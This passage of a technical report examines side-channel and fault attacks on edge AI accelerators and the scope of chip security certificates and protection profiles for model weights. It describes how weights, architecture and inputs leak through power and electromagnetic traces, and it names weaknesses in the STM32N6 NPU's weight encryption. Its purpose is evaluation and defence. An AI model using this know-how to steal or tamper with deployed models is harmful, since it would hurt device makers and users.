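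Losing one asset can endanger another. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) studies a device that shows only the winning class. To make an adversarial example, an attacker wants to know how each pixel affects the class scores. They can estimate this by running the network twice per pixel, once with the pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker. A 784-pixel image takes 1,568 runs.

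If the device outputs only the class, the two runs usually give the same answer and the attacker learns nothing. Coqueret and Sentieys recovered the hidden scores from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions, after modeling the leakage on an identical device that they controlled. They did not need the weights, so an attacker could use such emissions to help fool a chip even if its weights stay secret.

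### How parallel hardware affects weight theft

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues measured how much protection an accelerator gets from doing many multiplications at once. In their design, each unit computes one neuron of a layer, and at every step all units multiply the same input by their own weights.

The design ran on an FPGA with 8-bit weights, and each trace recorded the whole chip's power use. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover its first two weights together, out of 65,536 possible pairs. With four units, correlation power analysis (CPA) could still find correct weights. With eight, it found none, even from 100,000 traces. In simulations without noise, the correct guess still ranked first with up to about 15 units.

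More traces would probably not help. When other circuits process unrelated data, they add noise that an attacker can average out. Here, the other units process the same input as the target, so their power use rises and falls with the attacker's predictions. A wrong guess about the target can match the chip's total power better than the correct one does. For the eighth multiplication in a run, the correct guess's correlation with $n$ units approximately follows

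$$\rho(n) = 0.482\,e^{-0.507n} + 0.393$$

It levels off near 0.39 instead of falling to zero, but some wrong guesses correlate even more strongly.

Brosch and colleagues conclude that a design with more than 15 such units does not need masking if the only threat is an attacker who measures the whole chip's power. This conclusion is too strong for a certification rule because they tested only attacks that predict the power of one unit. They also estimate that a local electromagnetic probe that picked up four or fewer units would make their FPGA vulnerable again.

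How the work is arranged matters as much as the number of units. On the graphics processor studied in *Kraken*, a group of threads multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. An attacker can predict all 16 products for each candidate weight and add up their expected power, so the parallel work strengthens the signal. When *Kraken* also combined three such groups of products, one correct weight reached rank 0 after just over 10,000 traces. The experiment isolated that weight by setting the other inputs to zero, which an attacker can't always do.

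Parallel units that hide a model's weights may not hide its architecture. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, examined the smallest version of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. It can run eight multiplier units that all receive the same input, much like the FPGA design that resisted CPA. The researchers recovered properties such as the number of layers and the filter sizes from its power use and timing with more than 95% accuracy, even with Linux running in the background. These properties affect how long each operation takes and the overall shape of the trace, so the attacker doesn't need to separate one multiplier from another.

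### How parallel hardware affects input privacy

The user's inputs may even be easier to recognise on more parallel hardware. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tried to work out what kind of picture an FPGA was processing. The FPGA ran a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. They recorded one electromagnetic trace for each of 10,000 images, used 9,000 to train and tune a classifier, and tested it on the remaining 1,000. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

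They tried three levels of folding. High folding means that fewer operations run in parallel.

| Folding | Images per second | Categories guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| High | 241 | 26.6% |
| Medium | 1,531 | 39.2% |
| Low | 3,144 | 50.2% |

The most parallel version was the fastest and leaked the most about its inputs. With 1,000 test traces, the uncertainty is about three percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. But folding changed where on the chip the signal was strongest, so Liu and colleagues measured the high-folding version at a different spot, which makes the comparison imperfect.

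They studied a different design than Brosch and colleagues did, and measured emissions instead of power. Showing that the same change protects the weights and exposes the inputs would require an experiment on a single chip. Even so, the results are reason enough not to infer one kind of security from the other.

The classifier worked poorly on other versions of the hardware, with accuracy mostly around 10% and never much above 15%. This limitation does little to protect a mass-produced camera, because an attacker can buy the same camera to train on. The attacker also needs only one trace of the victim's input. Meyers's reconstructions from single voltage recordings suggest that an attacker may be able to recover the picture itself, not only its category.

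### No detectable leakage up to a set number of traces

Evaluators could call a chip secure if a leakage test finds no difference with $N$ traces. They would not have to predict which attack someone will use, and laboratories already have the equipment. Designers would also have a clear target.

Choosing a sensible $N$ for a network is hard. A chip can replace a cryptographic key after a fixed number of uses, which limits how many traces anyone can collect for one key. But a camera that runs its network ten times a second produces a million traces in 28 hours and 315 million in a year, all with the same weights. Each trace may also contain many uses of a weight, which the attacks in *Kraken* exploit.

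The result also depends heavily on which test the laboratory runs. CPA could not recover the weights of the eight-unit FPGA design, but the design would almost certainly fail a test that compares fixed and random inputs, because loading the next input produced the strongest feature in its traces. To pass, its designers might have to mask everything, which can double the running time. But a chip that leaks only when it loads constant weights would pass the same test.

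To apply this definition, a laboratory would need a separate test for each asset. For the weights, it could compare traces recorded with fixed weights to traces recorded with random ones. For inputs, Liu and colleagues compared traces from one category of image with traces from all the others. Passing these tests would be useful evidence about specific leaks, but a poor definition of security for the whole product.

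### A minimum attack cost

Evaluators could instead require a minimum attack potential, as they do for smart cards. This requirement covers fault attacks as well as leakage. It also suits the owner's commercial interest, because a competitor has little reason to steal a network if training a similar one is cheaper.

A score requires an agreed standard for the copy, and it can quickly become outdated when researchers find a better model of the chip, as they did in *Kraken*.

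A laboratory that attacks a network from the first layer to the last might run out of time before it reaches the layers that matter. Instead, it could test each layer separately by giving its attackers the correct outputs of all earlier layers. Coqueret and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. In the fourth layer of the 935,370-parameter network, the largest weight error was about 27,000 times smaller when the attacker knew the earlier layers perfectly.

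This shortcut overstates the attacker's strength, which is acceptable in certification. If the attack fails on a layer even with this help, errors from earlier layers will only make a real attack harder. If it succeeds, the laboratory still has to check whether a complete attack would work.

### Physical theft no cheaper than copying by queries

A product that answers questions will always reveal something about its network. Evaluators could accept this and require only that physical access doesn't make copying easier.

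In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) applied this standard to software protection. They studied trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that other software can't read. Running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower, so developers often protect only part of it. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of dividing a network, such as protecting only the last layers or only the largest weights.

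The attackers started with the exposed part of the network and a public network, then trained the copy on the device's answers. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without the exposed part. Exposing the whole network raised the factor only to 4.24, so partial protection prevented little of the theft. The experiment excluded side channels, but a laboratory could use the same comparison for them by treating whatever the attacker learns from traces as the exposed part.

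If $F_{\text{query}}(Q)$ is the fidelity of the best copy the laboratory can make with $Q$ queries, and $F_{\text{trace}}(Q,T)$ the fidelity when it can also use $T$ traces, the requirement is

$$F_{\text{trace}}(Q,T) - F_{\text{query}}(Q) \le \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest advantage the evaluators will accept. The shortened MobileNet would fail for any reasonable $\Delta$. Its copy reached 88.4% fidelity with side-channel information, whereas a network trained only on the answers to the same queries reached 21.1%.

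However, those queries were random images, which are poor training data. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best trained copy reached 93.4% fidelity when the attacker had all the original training data and settings. A fair test would give both attackers the same realistic images and let them choose their queries.

This definition avoids spending money on protection that doesn't help. Dubey and colleagues similarly suggested that a smaller, slightly leaky gate might be good enough. But the requirement weakens as query attacks improve, so a chip that fails now could pass later with the same hardware. Research on such attacks is still active. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) tries to recover whole networks from their labels alone, and finds this much harder than recovering only the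 neurons' signs.

The result also depends on what the product shows its users. All 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked showed only a label. A product that gave detailed scores without limiting queries would be easier to copy, so its chip would need less protection to meet this definition. The definition also doesn't cover forced errors or the privacy of inputs.

### A limit on the quality of the copy

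The owner's main worry is usually that someone will end up with a good copy of the model. A definition of "secure" could address this by limiting the accuracy or fidelity of any copy an attacker can make. Managers and courts would find such a limit easier to understand than a trace count.

The fidelity limit has to be higher than what people can achieve without attacking the device. If two companies independently train networks that are each right on 98% of images, the networks agree on at least 96% of them. A limit of 90% would then be impossible to meet, however well the chip hid its weights.

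Measuring fidelity on ordinary images can miss other dangers. A 90% limit would have accepted the copy of MobileNet, although adversarial examples made with the copy nearly always worked on the original, so the laboratory would have to measure their success separately. A thief with suitable data could also train a poor copy until it exceeded the limit, so the test must include this further training.

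Measuring fidelity is simple once the laboratory has a copy. With 10,000 images that the attackers haven't seen, the uncertainty is at most one percentage point either way, but only for images like those in the test. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks agree on every possible input is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Showing that nobody could make a better copy is even harder, so the limit is meaningful only together with a budget of traces, queries and time.

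### What a protection profile would have to state

For weights, the most defensible definition of "secure" is the comparison with query-only copying, provided that both attackers have fixed budgets and the laboratory measures adversarial transfer as well as fidelity. Inputs and correct answers need their own criteria. A protection profile for edge models would have to set these out before any laboratory started work.

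A definition of "secure" should begin by listing the assets. The weights, biases and hidden scores are normally secret. The architecture is an asset only if the manufacturer hasn't used a public design. Some products adapt a public network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that changes only a small set of weights. Those weights are then the secret, so an attacker has much less to recover.

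The threats should specify who the attackers are and what access they have. A doorbell's owner can open it, choose its inputs and record millions of runs. A passer-by may get only one trace, recorded from a short distance while the doorbell processes a visitor's face. The profile should also specify whether attackers can practise on an identical device with known weights, and whether they can use local probes, lasers or heat. Leaving out local probes would make parallel hardware look much safer than it is.

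Several assumptions affect the result and are easy to overlook:

- The profile must state whether the product shows labels or scores, and how many queries it allows.
- It must fix the number format, the compiler settings and the arrangement of parallel work. The format alone can reveal something. As *Kraken* points out, common methods of converting weights to integers map the largest weight in each block to a known value.
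- It must say whether attackers can watch the connection to external memory. Batina and colleagues describe an attack that worked out a network's layers from the pattern of memory accesses, which remains visible even if the data is encrypted.
- It must say what training data the attackers have.

The pass criterion can then differ for each asset. The numbers below are only illustrations for a doorbell camera.

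| Asset | Pass criterion | How a laboratory could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | With 10 million traces and 100,000 queries, the best copy has at most 2 points more fidelity than a copy from queries alone, and its adversarial examples transfer hardly more often | Attack each layer with the earlier ones known, then train both copies on the same images |
| Architecture, if secret | An attacker can't pick the right design from ten candidates much more often than by chance | Train a classifier on traces from all ten designs |
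| Inputs | From one trace, an attacker guesses the category at most 2 points more often than from the public answer alone | Train a classifier on one doorbell and test it on another |
| Correct answers | Forcing a chosen answer takes at least 21 points of attack potential | Try fault attacks and score the easiest one |

Testing the input criterion would require a larger experiment than the one Liu and colleagues ran. If the attacker's accuracy is near 10%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 test traces.

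The profile would also have to cover updates, since a manufacturer may retrain a product's network several times. Brosch and colleagues got similar results with random weights and weights from a trained layer, which suggests that a laboratory could test some kinds of leakage once and reuse the result for later versions with the same structure. The quality of a stolen copy depends on the network, however, so the laboratory would have to measure that again after a major retraining.

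## What the certificates of current AI chips cover

Several chips with NPUs already have security certificates, but these may not cover the neural network. The best-documented example is a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics. The company claims side-channel protection for the chip's encryption engines, but not for its NPU or the weights the NPU processes.

A certificate can leave out an NPU in two ways. The target of evaluation (TOE) may exclude it, for example because the laboratory evaluated only a separate security processor on the same chip. Or the TOE may be the whole chip, but the security target makes no claim about the NPU. The laboratory then has no reason to attack the NPU unless that would help it reach something else, such as a key. The name on a certificate often doesn't show which case applies.

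### Two certificates for the STM32N6

The STM32N6 is ST's first microcontroller with an in-house NPU, the Neural-ART accelerator. According to PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* (2025), the chip received a Level 3 certificate on 26 April 2025, with Riscure as the test laboratory. The certificate applies to hardware version 2.0 and version 5.1 of the boot ROM, the permanent program that runs first when the chip starts. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, also lists a SESIP level 3 certificate for this product, dated 2 April 2025.

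The PSA certificate's page gives the NPU's speed, up to 600 billion operations per second, in a general product description that also mentions the camera interface and the graphics accelerator. This description is not a list of what the laboratory evaluated.

The STM32N6x7 chips have an NPU and the STM32N6x5 chips do not, according to *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML*. Both certificates use the name STM32N65x, which fits the 655 and the 657. The security target, technical note TN1562, has STM32N6x7 in its title. Only the STM32N657 fits both names, so the evaluation almost certainly involved a chip with an NPU. The STM32N647 also has an NPU but doesn't fit the name on the certificates, so a manufacturer that uses it should ask ST whether they apply.

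STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025) is a guide for manufacturers who want to use the chip in its certified form. It describes the TOE as a microcontroller and places ST's software packages outside it, so the NPU may be physically inside the TOE. The guide gives detailed instructions for secure start-up, random numbers, cryptography, key storage and memory firewalls, but it never mentions the NPU. ST's general overview of the chip's security features, *Security with STM32N6*, doesn't mention the NPU either.

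The guide is only indirect evidence, because the security target defines exactly what the certificate covers. Still, a manufacturer has to follow the guide to get the certified level of protection. If ST had claimed that the NPU resists power analysis, the guide would be the natural place to explain how to use that protection.

### Where ST claims side-channel protection

ST says two of the chip's engines resist side-channel attacks, fault injection and timing analysis. The secure AES engine (SAES) encrypts and decrypts data, and the public key accelerator handles RSA and elliptic-curve operations with private keys. The chip also has a faster AES engine without this protection. It takes 11 clock cycles per 16-byte block, according to the chapter *3. System security* in ST's reference manual. SAES takes 480 cycles with a 128-bit key, according to the chapter *48. Secure AES coprocessor (SAES)*.

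The certified configuration leaves many decisions to the manufacturer. The chip must check the signature on its start-up software, but encrypting that software is optional. The tamper sensors are off by default. The firewalls that separate programs are in their reset state, in which those in front of peripherals such as the NPU let all software through. ST warns in the manual that any program with access to the NPU's configuration port can reach any data the NPU can. A manufacturer must therefore close this port before running untrusted software on the chip.

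A doorbell camera could use the certified configuration and still store its neural network unencrypted in an external memory chip. The certificate would remain valid because ST never promised to keep the network secret.

ST also requires the manufacturer's software to defend sensitive operations against faults. The software should perform each operation twice, compare the results and add random delays. For AES, it should decrypt the encrypted data and check that the result matches the original. A manufacturer could apply the same idea to a face-recognition lock by running the network twice and comparing the results before opening the door. A single fault would then be less useful to a burglar, but someone trying to steal the weights would get two traces for every picture.

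### How the NPU decrypts weights

The STM32N6 has no built-in flash memory because ST makes the chip with a 16-nanometre process that doesn't support built-in flash. The only permanent memory for the manufacturer's data is 1.5 kilobytes of one-time programmable fuses. A trained network has to be stored in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. A thief can desolder that memory chip or record the data as it passes between the two chips.

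To prevent this kind of theft, ST offers weight encryption. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide to the feature, describes the procedure:

1. The developer compiles the network with an option that prepares the NPU to receive encrypted weights.
2. A script sends the weights to an STM32N6 board, where the NPU's own hardware encrypts them, and then saves the result.
3. The developer writes the encrypted weights to the product's external memory.
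4. When the product runs, its software loads a 128-bit key into the NPU.
5. The NPU decrypts the weights as it fetches them, which adds three or four clock cycles of delay.

ST's protected AES engine, the SAES, would be too slow for this. ST's example network recognises handwritten digits, has 20,625 bytes of weights and takes 0.241 milliseconds per inference, or about 193,000 cycles of the 800 MHz processor. Decrypting those weights with the SAES would take about 619,000 cycles, which is more than three times as long as the inference even if the SAES ran at the processor's full speed.

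The chip has another engine for external memory, the memory cipher engine (MCE), but it adds a delay of at least 11 cycles and works in 16-byte blocks. ST considers that too slow for the NPU, which transfers 8 bytes at a time, so it gave the NPU its own cipher. *20. Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)* describes this cipher as based on Keccak-p[200], a small relative of the function behind the SHA-3 hash standard. It runs 9 or 12 rounds of a scrambling step. ST's tools use 12, which STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU on STM32N6* calls a compromise between security and latency.

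The encrypted result depends on the key, the memory address and a number called the encryption ID. Encrypting data twice with the same settings restores the original, which suggests that the cipher calculates a mask from the settings and combines it with the data by XOR. For example, a weight of 100 is 01100100 in binary. If the mask is 10110010, the memory chip stores 11010110. Applying the same mask again restores 01100100.

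A manufacturer whose network fits in the chip's 4.2 megabytes of internal memory could instead use the SAES to decrypt the weights once at start-up and keep them there. Filling that memory would take about 0.16 seconds at the same optimistic speed. This would protect the stored weights with an engine that ST names in its certification guide.

### Leakage after decryption

ST describes weight encryption as protection "during storage and transfer". A thief without the key can't use the contents of the external memory chip. But the NPU has to multiply by the decrypted weights, so encryption doesn't stop an attack on the multiplications.

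An attacker could collect traces quickly. At 0.241 milliseconds per inference, the example network runs a million times in about four minutes, although sending the inputs and saving the traces would take longer. The NPU's parallel design may help to hide the weights. Its four convolution units can each multiply 72 pairs of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, so its power use can combine 288 products. Far fewer units defeated a simple attack on the FPGA that Brosch and colleagues tested. But a local electromagnetic probe may get around this protection, so only measurements on the STM32N6 could show how well its weights are hidden.

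The layer structure is probably easier to find. The example network runs as 15 processing steps. Most take 5 to 8 microseconds, and the longest two take 68 and 74. The processor normally sets up each step and waits for it to finish, which could leave visible boundaries in a trace. ST's tools also don't encrypt the instructions that configure the NPU, so a manufacturer that wants to hide the structure has to encrypt its software separately.

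The NPU's cipher gives attackers a new target, a secret key like those in smart cards. Anyone who recovers the key can decrypt the whole file and get every weight exactly. The example network uses the cipher about 2,600 times per inference, with the same key but a different address each time. If the attacker knows the addresses, correlation power analysis (CPA) is a promising way to recover the key.

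The attack could still be hard. The cipher takes three cycles for 9 rounds and four for 12, which suggests that it completes three rounds per cycle. If so, its registers may never hold the early values that an attacker can predict from a few key bits. But ST describes only the NPU's cipher's speed, while it describes the SAES as resistant to differential power analysis. An evaluation of weight theft would have to test both the cipher and the multiplications.

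### Data that stays readable

ST states that decrypted data never leaves the NPU, but its guide describes an exception for layers that the NPU can't run. The processor runs these layers in software, and if their weights are encrypted, the NPU first decrypts them into ordinary working memory for the processor to read. In the digit network, the only software layer is the final softmax, which has no weights. A developer can check the compiler's report to see whether another network is affected.

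The tools also leave activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, unencrypted. The hardware could encrypt them, but the tools don't yet support it. The example network needs only 4 kilobytes for activations, which fit easily inside the chip. A much larger network might need external memory, where an attacker with a probe could record what goes into a layer and what comes out. The attacker could then calculate the layer's weights and biases without measuring power. For a neuron with 784 weights and a bias, this would take 785 suitable inputs, or somewhat more because the chip rounds its results.

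Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from changing the weights. If the cipher works by XOR, flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the weight. In the example above, flipping the first bit of 11010110 gives 01010110, which the NPU decrypts to 11100100. If the weight is a signed 8-bit number, it changes from 100 to −28. Dumont, Hector and colleagues needed a laser to change weights stored inside a microcontroller, but here an attacker could rewrite the external memory chip. The manufacturer's software can prevent this by checking a signature on the weights, if the attacker can't change them after the check.

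Updates can also leak information about the weights. ST's current tools always set the encryption ID to zero, so if the manufacturer also reuses the key and memory addresses, any 8-byte group that an update leaves unchanged will encrypt to the same bytes. An attacker with both encrypted versions can therefore see which weights the manufacturer retrained. With an XOR cipher, they can also calculate the XOR of each old weight and its new value. Changing the key with each update prevents this.

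The manufacturer has to manage the key, and how it does so would not affect the certificate. ST's sample project comes with a default key that anyone can read in the documentation, so a developer who forgets to replace it gets almost no protection. The product's software has to write the key into the NPU before inference, so it must also keep the key safe.

### A driver that encrypted with a key of zero

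In November 2025, seven months after the PSA certificate, STMicroelectronics published security advisory SA0054, *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025). Because of a programming error, the driver for the memory cipher engine (MCE), the slower engine for external memory, didn't configure the hardware correctly, and the engine encrypted with a key of zero. Someone with physical access to a product could then read external memory that only this engine protected.

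The fault affected versions 1.2.0 and earlier of ST's main software package for the chip, and versions 1.3.0 and earlier of a package for the FreeRTOS operating system. It didn't affect the NPU's own cipher. But a manufacturer that relied on the MCE to hide a network's activations or its control program could have exposed them without noticing, because the product would have worked normally.

ST's certification guide excludes software packages from the TOE, and the PSA certificate lists only the hardware and the boot ROM, so the advisory didn't contradict the certificate. A leakage test wouldn't have found the fault either, because even perfect masking can't protect encrypted data from an attacker who already knows the key.

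A simple functional test could have revealed the problem. A developer can encrypt the same data at the same address with two different keys and compare the contents of the external memory. If the contents are identical, the hardware is ignoring the keys. Manufacturers should run such tests on the finished product, with the software version they ship.

STMicroelectronics' *Cybersecurity information for certified products* (2026) states that the evaluation covers only the part of the product that the security target defines. Manufacturers must assess the risks of everything else themselves and check that their version and configuration match the certified ones.

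### Larger ST processors and secure enclaves

The STM32MP2 is a series of larger ST processors that can run Linux. PSA Certified (2026) issued a Level 3 certificate for three groups of these chips on 27 July 2026, after an evaluation by Keysight Riscure. TrustCB lists a SESIP level 3 certificate for them dated one day earlier, and an older one from December 2024 for the STM32MP25 alone. The product description in the PSA certificate includes "advanced edge AI capabilities", but the certificate contains no TOE boundary and no specific claim about side channels.

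Both ST chips have PSA Level 3 certificates, but the STM32N6 certificate cites version 1.0 of the scheme's documents and the STM32MP2 certificate cites version 2.1. Buyers comparing the chips should read both security targets instead of relying on the level.

NXP took a narrower approach with its i.MX93, a processor with an NPU. The product listed on its SESIP level 3 certificate is the EdgeLock Secure Enclave, a separate security block inside the chip. Given that name, the TOE probably doesn't include the NPU. Riscure did the evaluation, and TrustCB dates the certificate 10 June 2024.

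TrustCB lists a SESIP level 3 certificate for the Infineon Edge Protect Secure Enclave, dated 4 November 2025, with SGS Brightsight as the laboratory. TrustCB doesn't list PSOC Edge, Infineon's family of microcontrollers for edge AI, or any SESIP level 4 certificate for Infineon. The enclave's certificate is not evidence that PSOC Edge has a PSA Level 4 certificate, but PSOC Edge could still have one, because PSA Certified keeps its own register.

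### Qualcomm's secure processor

The strictest of these evaluations covered a security processor inside the Snapdragon 8 Gen 5, a phone chip. *Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* (Mujal, 2026) reports that it met EAL5 with additions, including AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of resistance to attack. Keysight's Riscure laboratory in Delft evaluated the processor, and TrustCB issued the certification report on 9 January 2026.

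The report lists the main components of the TOE as the SPU300's own circuit, its ROM code, its operating software and three system applications, two of which handle cryptography. The phone chip's GPU and NPU are not on the list. The certified services include secure storage, secure start-up, key management, AES, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

Mujal also gives an unusually clear account of the testing effort. The evaluators spent 40.4 weeks on testing. Side-channel attacks took up 54% of the penetration testing and fault attacks 45%. Side-channel testing therefore took at most about 22 weeks, which assumes that all of the testing was penetration testing. The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerability.

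Even here, the evaluation does not cover every function inside the certified block. The SPU300 offers post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, but according to the report, these services are outside the scope. An NPU could likewise be excluded from the evaluation of a chip whose certificate seems to cover everything.

The SPU300 could help protect a neural network in storage, since it can encrypt data that the phone keeps elsewhere. But to run the network on the phone's NPU, the phone would have to decrypt the weights outside the certified processor. A developer could instead run a very small network as an application on the SPU300. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory can evaluate an application on top of a certified platform, and the SPU300's evaluators prepared a document for this purpose. The laboratory would still have to test the network's multiplications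 for leakage, because the certified cryptographic services don't perform them.

The table compares the certificates.

| Chip | Certificate | Laboratory | Certified product | Public evidence on side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32N6 | SESIP 3 and PSA Level 3, April 2025 | Riscure | STM32N65x hardware and boot ROM | Claimed for the secure AES and public-key engines |
| STM32MP2 | SESIP 3 and PSA Level 3, July 2026 | Riscure | Three groups of processors | No specific claim on the PSA certificate |
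| i.MX93 | SESIP 3, June 2024 | Riscure | EdgeLock Secure Enclave | None in TrustCB's list |
| Chips with Infineon's enclave | SESIP 3, November 2025 | SGS Brightsight | Edge Protect Secure Enclave | None in TrustCB's list |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 | EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, January 2026 | Riscure | SPU300 security processor | 54% of penetration testing |

### The search for a certified NPU

On 30 August 2026, TrustCB's SESIP list had about 100 entries, mostly microcontrollers, secure enclaves, memory chips, radio chips and security software. None named an NPU, a GPU or a neural network as the certified product, and none mentioned model weights.

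This evidence is limited because the list gives only names, dates, laboratories and levels. Nine entries omit even the product's name. Others name a complete chip that has an NPU, such as Himax's HX6538 or NXP's MCX N94x. Only the security targets could show whether the developers made any claims about those NPUs.

TrustCB is also only one certification body. ST directs its customers to GlobalPlatform's portal for SESIP certificates, the Common Criteria portal, and the portal of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for certificates under the European version of Common Criteria. Any of these could list a certificate that covers an NPU. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a certificate for an AI chip should not be taken to cover its NPU unless the security target includes the NPU.

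A manufacturer can check whether a certificate covers computation on the NPU by looking for three things in the security target. The TOE description should include the NPU, the list of protected assets should include the weights or the user's inputs, and the listed security functions should include one that protects them while the NPU is computing. If the document mentions only encrypted storage, the weights are still exposed once the NPU has decrypted them.

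### Why the boundary stops at the keys

None of these vendors gives a specific reason for leaving out the NPU, but the scope of the certification schemes partly explains it. PSA Certified (2025) describes Level 3 as an evaluation of a chip's root of trust. ST writes that SESIP level 3 focuses on services such as secure start-up, storage, cryptography and updates. A chip maker can fully meet these requirements without protecting any of the multiplications in its NPU.

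The requirements also influence what engineers build. According to ST's manual, the side-channel protection of the SAES is necessary to reach level 3 under SESIP and PSA Certified. No such requirement applied to the NPU's cipher, which ST designed for low latency. If a scheme required protection for model weights, chip makers would have a similar reason to provide it, though the loss of speed would be a much bigger problem. The SAES is more than 40 times slower than the unprotected AES engine, and an NPU that slowed down that much would lose most of its purpose.

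Certifying an enclave separately has practical advantages too. An enclave performs a fixed set of functions, and a vendor may be able to reuse its design in several chips. An NPU's leakage depends on the network it runs, so testing one would probably take longer. The SPU300 took 40.4 weeks to test even though most of its functions were familiar cryptography.

These reasons explain why vendors start with keys, but the certificate for the Rambus AES accelerator suggests that evaluating an NPU is still possible. NPU makers would first need an agreed definition of security for model weights, and so far neither PSA Certified nor SESIP requires one for level 3.

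## Protection profiles and laws that could reach AI accelerators

A protection profile could define security for model weights consistently, because every vendor that follows it must make the same claims. A law could require manufacturers to protect those weights even if no customer asks for it. Several profiles and EU laws already nearly cover AI accelerators, but none explicitly requires a laboratory to check whether a network's weights leak during inference.

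### Three profiles compared

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the Common Criteria scheme in the United States. Its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) covers servers, PCs, laptops and tablets.

DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) covers security blocks inside larger products, such as secure enclaves. DSC-iTC is an international working group whose contributors include Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories, and the American and British certification schemes.

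PSA JSA's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022) is a template for network-connected cameras. PSA JSA's members include Arm, the certification body TrustCB and laboratories such as Riscure.

| | Computing platforms | Security components | Smart cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, April 2026 | 2.1, November 2025 | 0.4, May 2022 |
| AI hardware in scope | Graphics processors | No | Depends on the developer |
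| Model weights as an asset | Only implicitly | No | Yes |
| Physical side channels as a threat | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.1 | AVA_VAN.1 | AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3 |

### Graphics processors in a computing platform

NIAP defines a platform as the hardware and firmware that other software needs to run. Its list of typical components includes "graphics processing units". NPUs are not on the list, but the list only gives examples, and an NPU in a laptop does a similar job to a GPU.

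Operating systems and applications are "tenant software", which is outside the target of evaluation (TOE), so a neural network that an application loads is the tenant's data. The network may still deserve protection, because the listed threats include an attacker with physical access who reaches tenant data through "fault-injection, side-channel analysis" or other hardware attacks. Weights and inputs on a graphics processor count as tenant data.

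The requirements that address this threat are much narrower. The two mandatory ones cover test and debug ports, and the evaluator connects to each port to check that it doesn't reveal or change protected data. Requirements to detect or resist tampering apply only in some cases, and consumer laptops normally have to meet only the baseline. A laptop could therefore pass even if an antenna a metre away picked up leakage from its weights, as one did with the desktop graphics card in *Kraken*.

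NIAP lists a separate threat for side channels that software can exploit, in which one tenant uses physical effects to learn about another. Meyers's reconstruction of inputs on a shared FPGA is an attack of this kind. The only requirement NIAP lists against this threat concerns firmware updates. An update could stop programs from reading a power sensor too precisely, but it can't change how much current a multiplier draws.

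The vulnerability analysis is at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level, which Common Criteria calls a vulnerability survey. The evaluator mainly looks for publicly known weaknesses and tests whether an attacker with basic skills could exploit them. Such an attacker normally could not extract weights with a probe.

NIAP and DSC-iTC both require "exact conformance", which means a security target must contain the profile's mandatory requirements and may not contain any that the profile doesn't offer. NIAP also doesn't allow vendors to combine the computing-platform profile with add-on modules. A maker of graphics processors therefore couldn't include a claim about weight leakage in a certificate based on that profile, even if a laboratory had tested the claim thoroughly. The rule makes certificates easy to compare, but only NIAP can extend the profile.

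One provision would help buyers of AI chips by requiring the product's manual to make clear to administrators which security functions the evaluation covered. STM32N6 buyers who don't have the security target have to infer this from a certification guide that never mentions the NPU.

### A security block that guards keys

The profile for security components covers the protection of keys, identities and similar data. Its use cases are key storage, authentication and mobile payments. A manufacturer could use such a component to store the key for an encrypted neural network, but the NPU would still process the decrypted weights outside the component.

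Even the key gets limited protection against physical attacks. DSC-iTC's list of hardware attacks is nearly the same as NIAP's, except that it omits side-channel analysis. The requirement for physical resistance covers faults caused by "extreme temperatures and abnormal voltage", but it doesn't mention lasers or electromagnetic pulses.

The profile's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. DSC-iTC assumes that an attacker has "no prolonged, unsupervised physical access" and that the device's owner is not an attacker. This is reasonable for a company phone, because the company can revoke a stolen phone's credentials. But a competitor who buys a camera to copy its neural network can keep the camera for months, and nobody can revoke stolen weights. To protect weights, DSC-iTC would therefore have to change its assumptions about the attacker as well as add weights to its list of assets.

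### A camera profile that names the model

The smart-camera profile comes closest to protecting a neural network. It requires cameras that use AI to keep their "AI Data and AI Model" in secure storage, and it does not allow the developer to list them among the data stored in plaintext.

PSA JSA also describes a design in which the network runs in the chip's secure processing environment, the isolated part that handles start-up, updates and keys. In this design, ordinary software can use the network only through an interface, and the model is an asset that needs integrity and confidentiality. But the design is optional, and a camera that runs its network in the ordinary part of the chip has to protect only the stored file.

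The developer decides exactly which hardware the evaluation covers. The TOE would typically include the camera's main chip, but the template places "any video DSP" (a processor for video signals) in the surrounding environment. A developer might put a separate NPU there too.

At the lower of the profile's two levels, the camera doesn't have to resist physical attacks. The higher level requires a chip with a PSA Level 3 certificate and an AVA_VAN.3 analysis, and the camera must detect or stop a physical attacker before they compromise "any of the other functional requirements".

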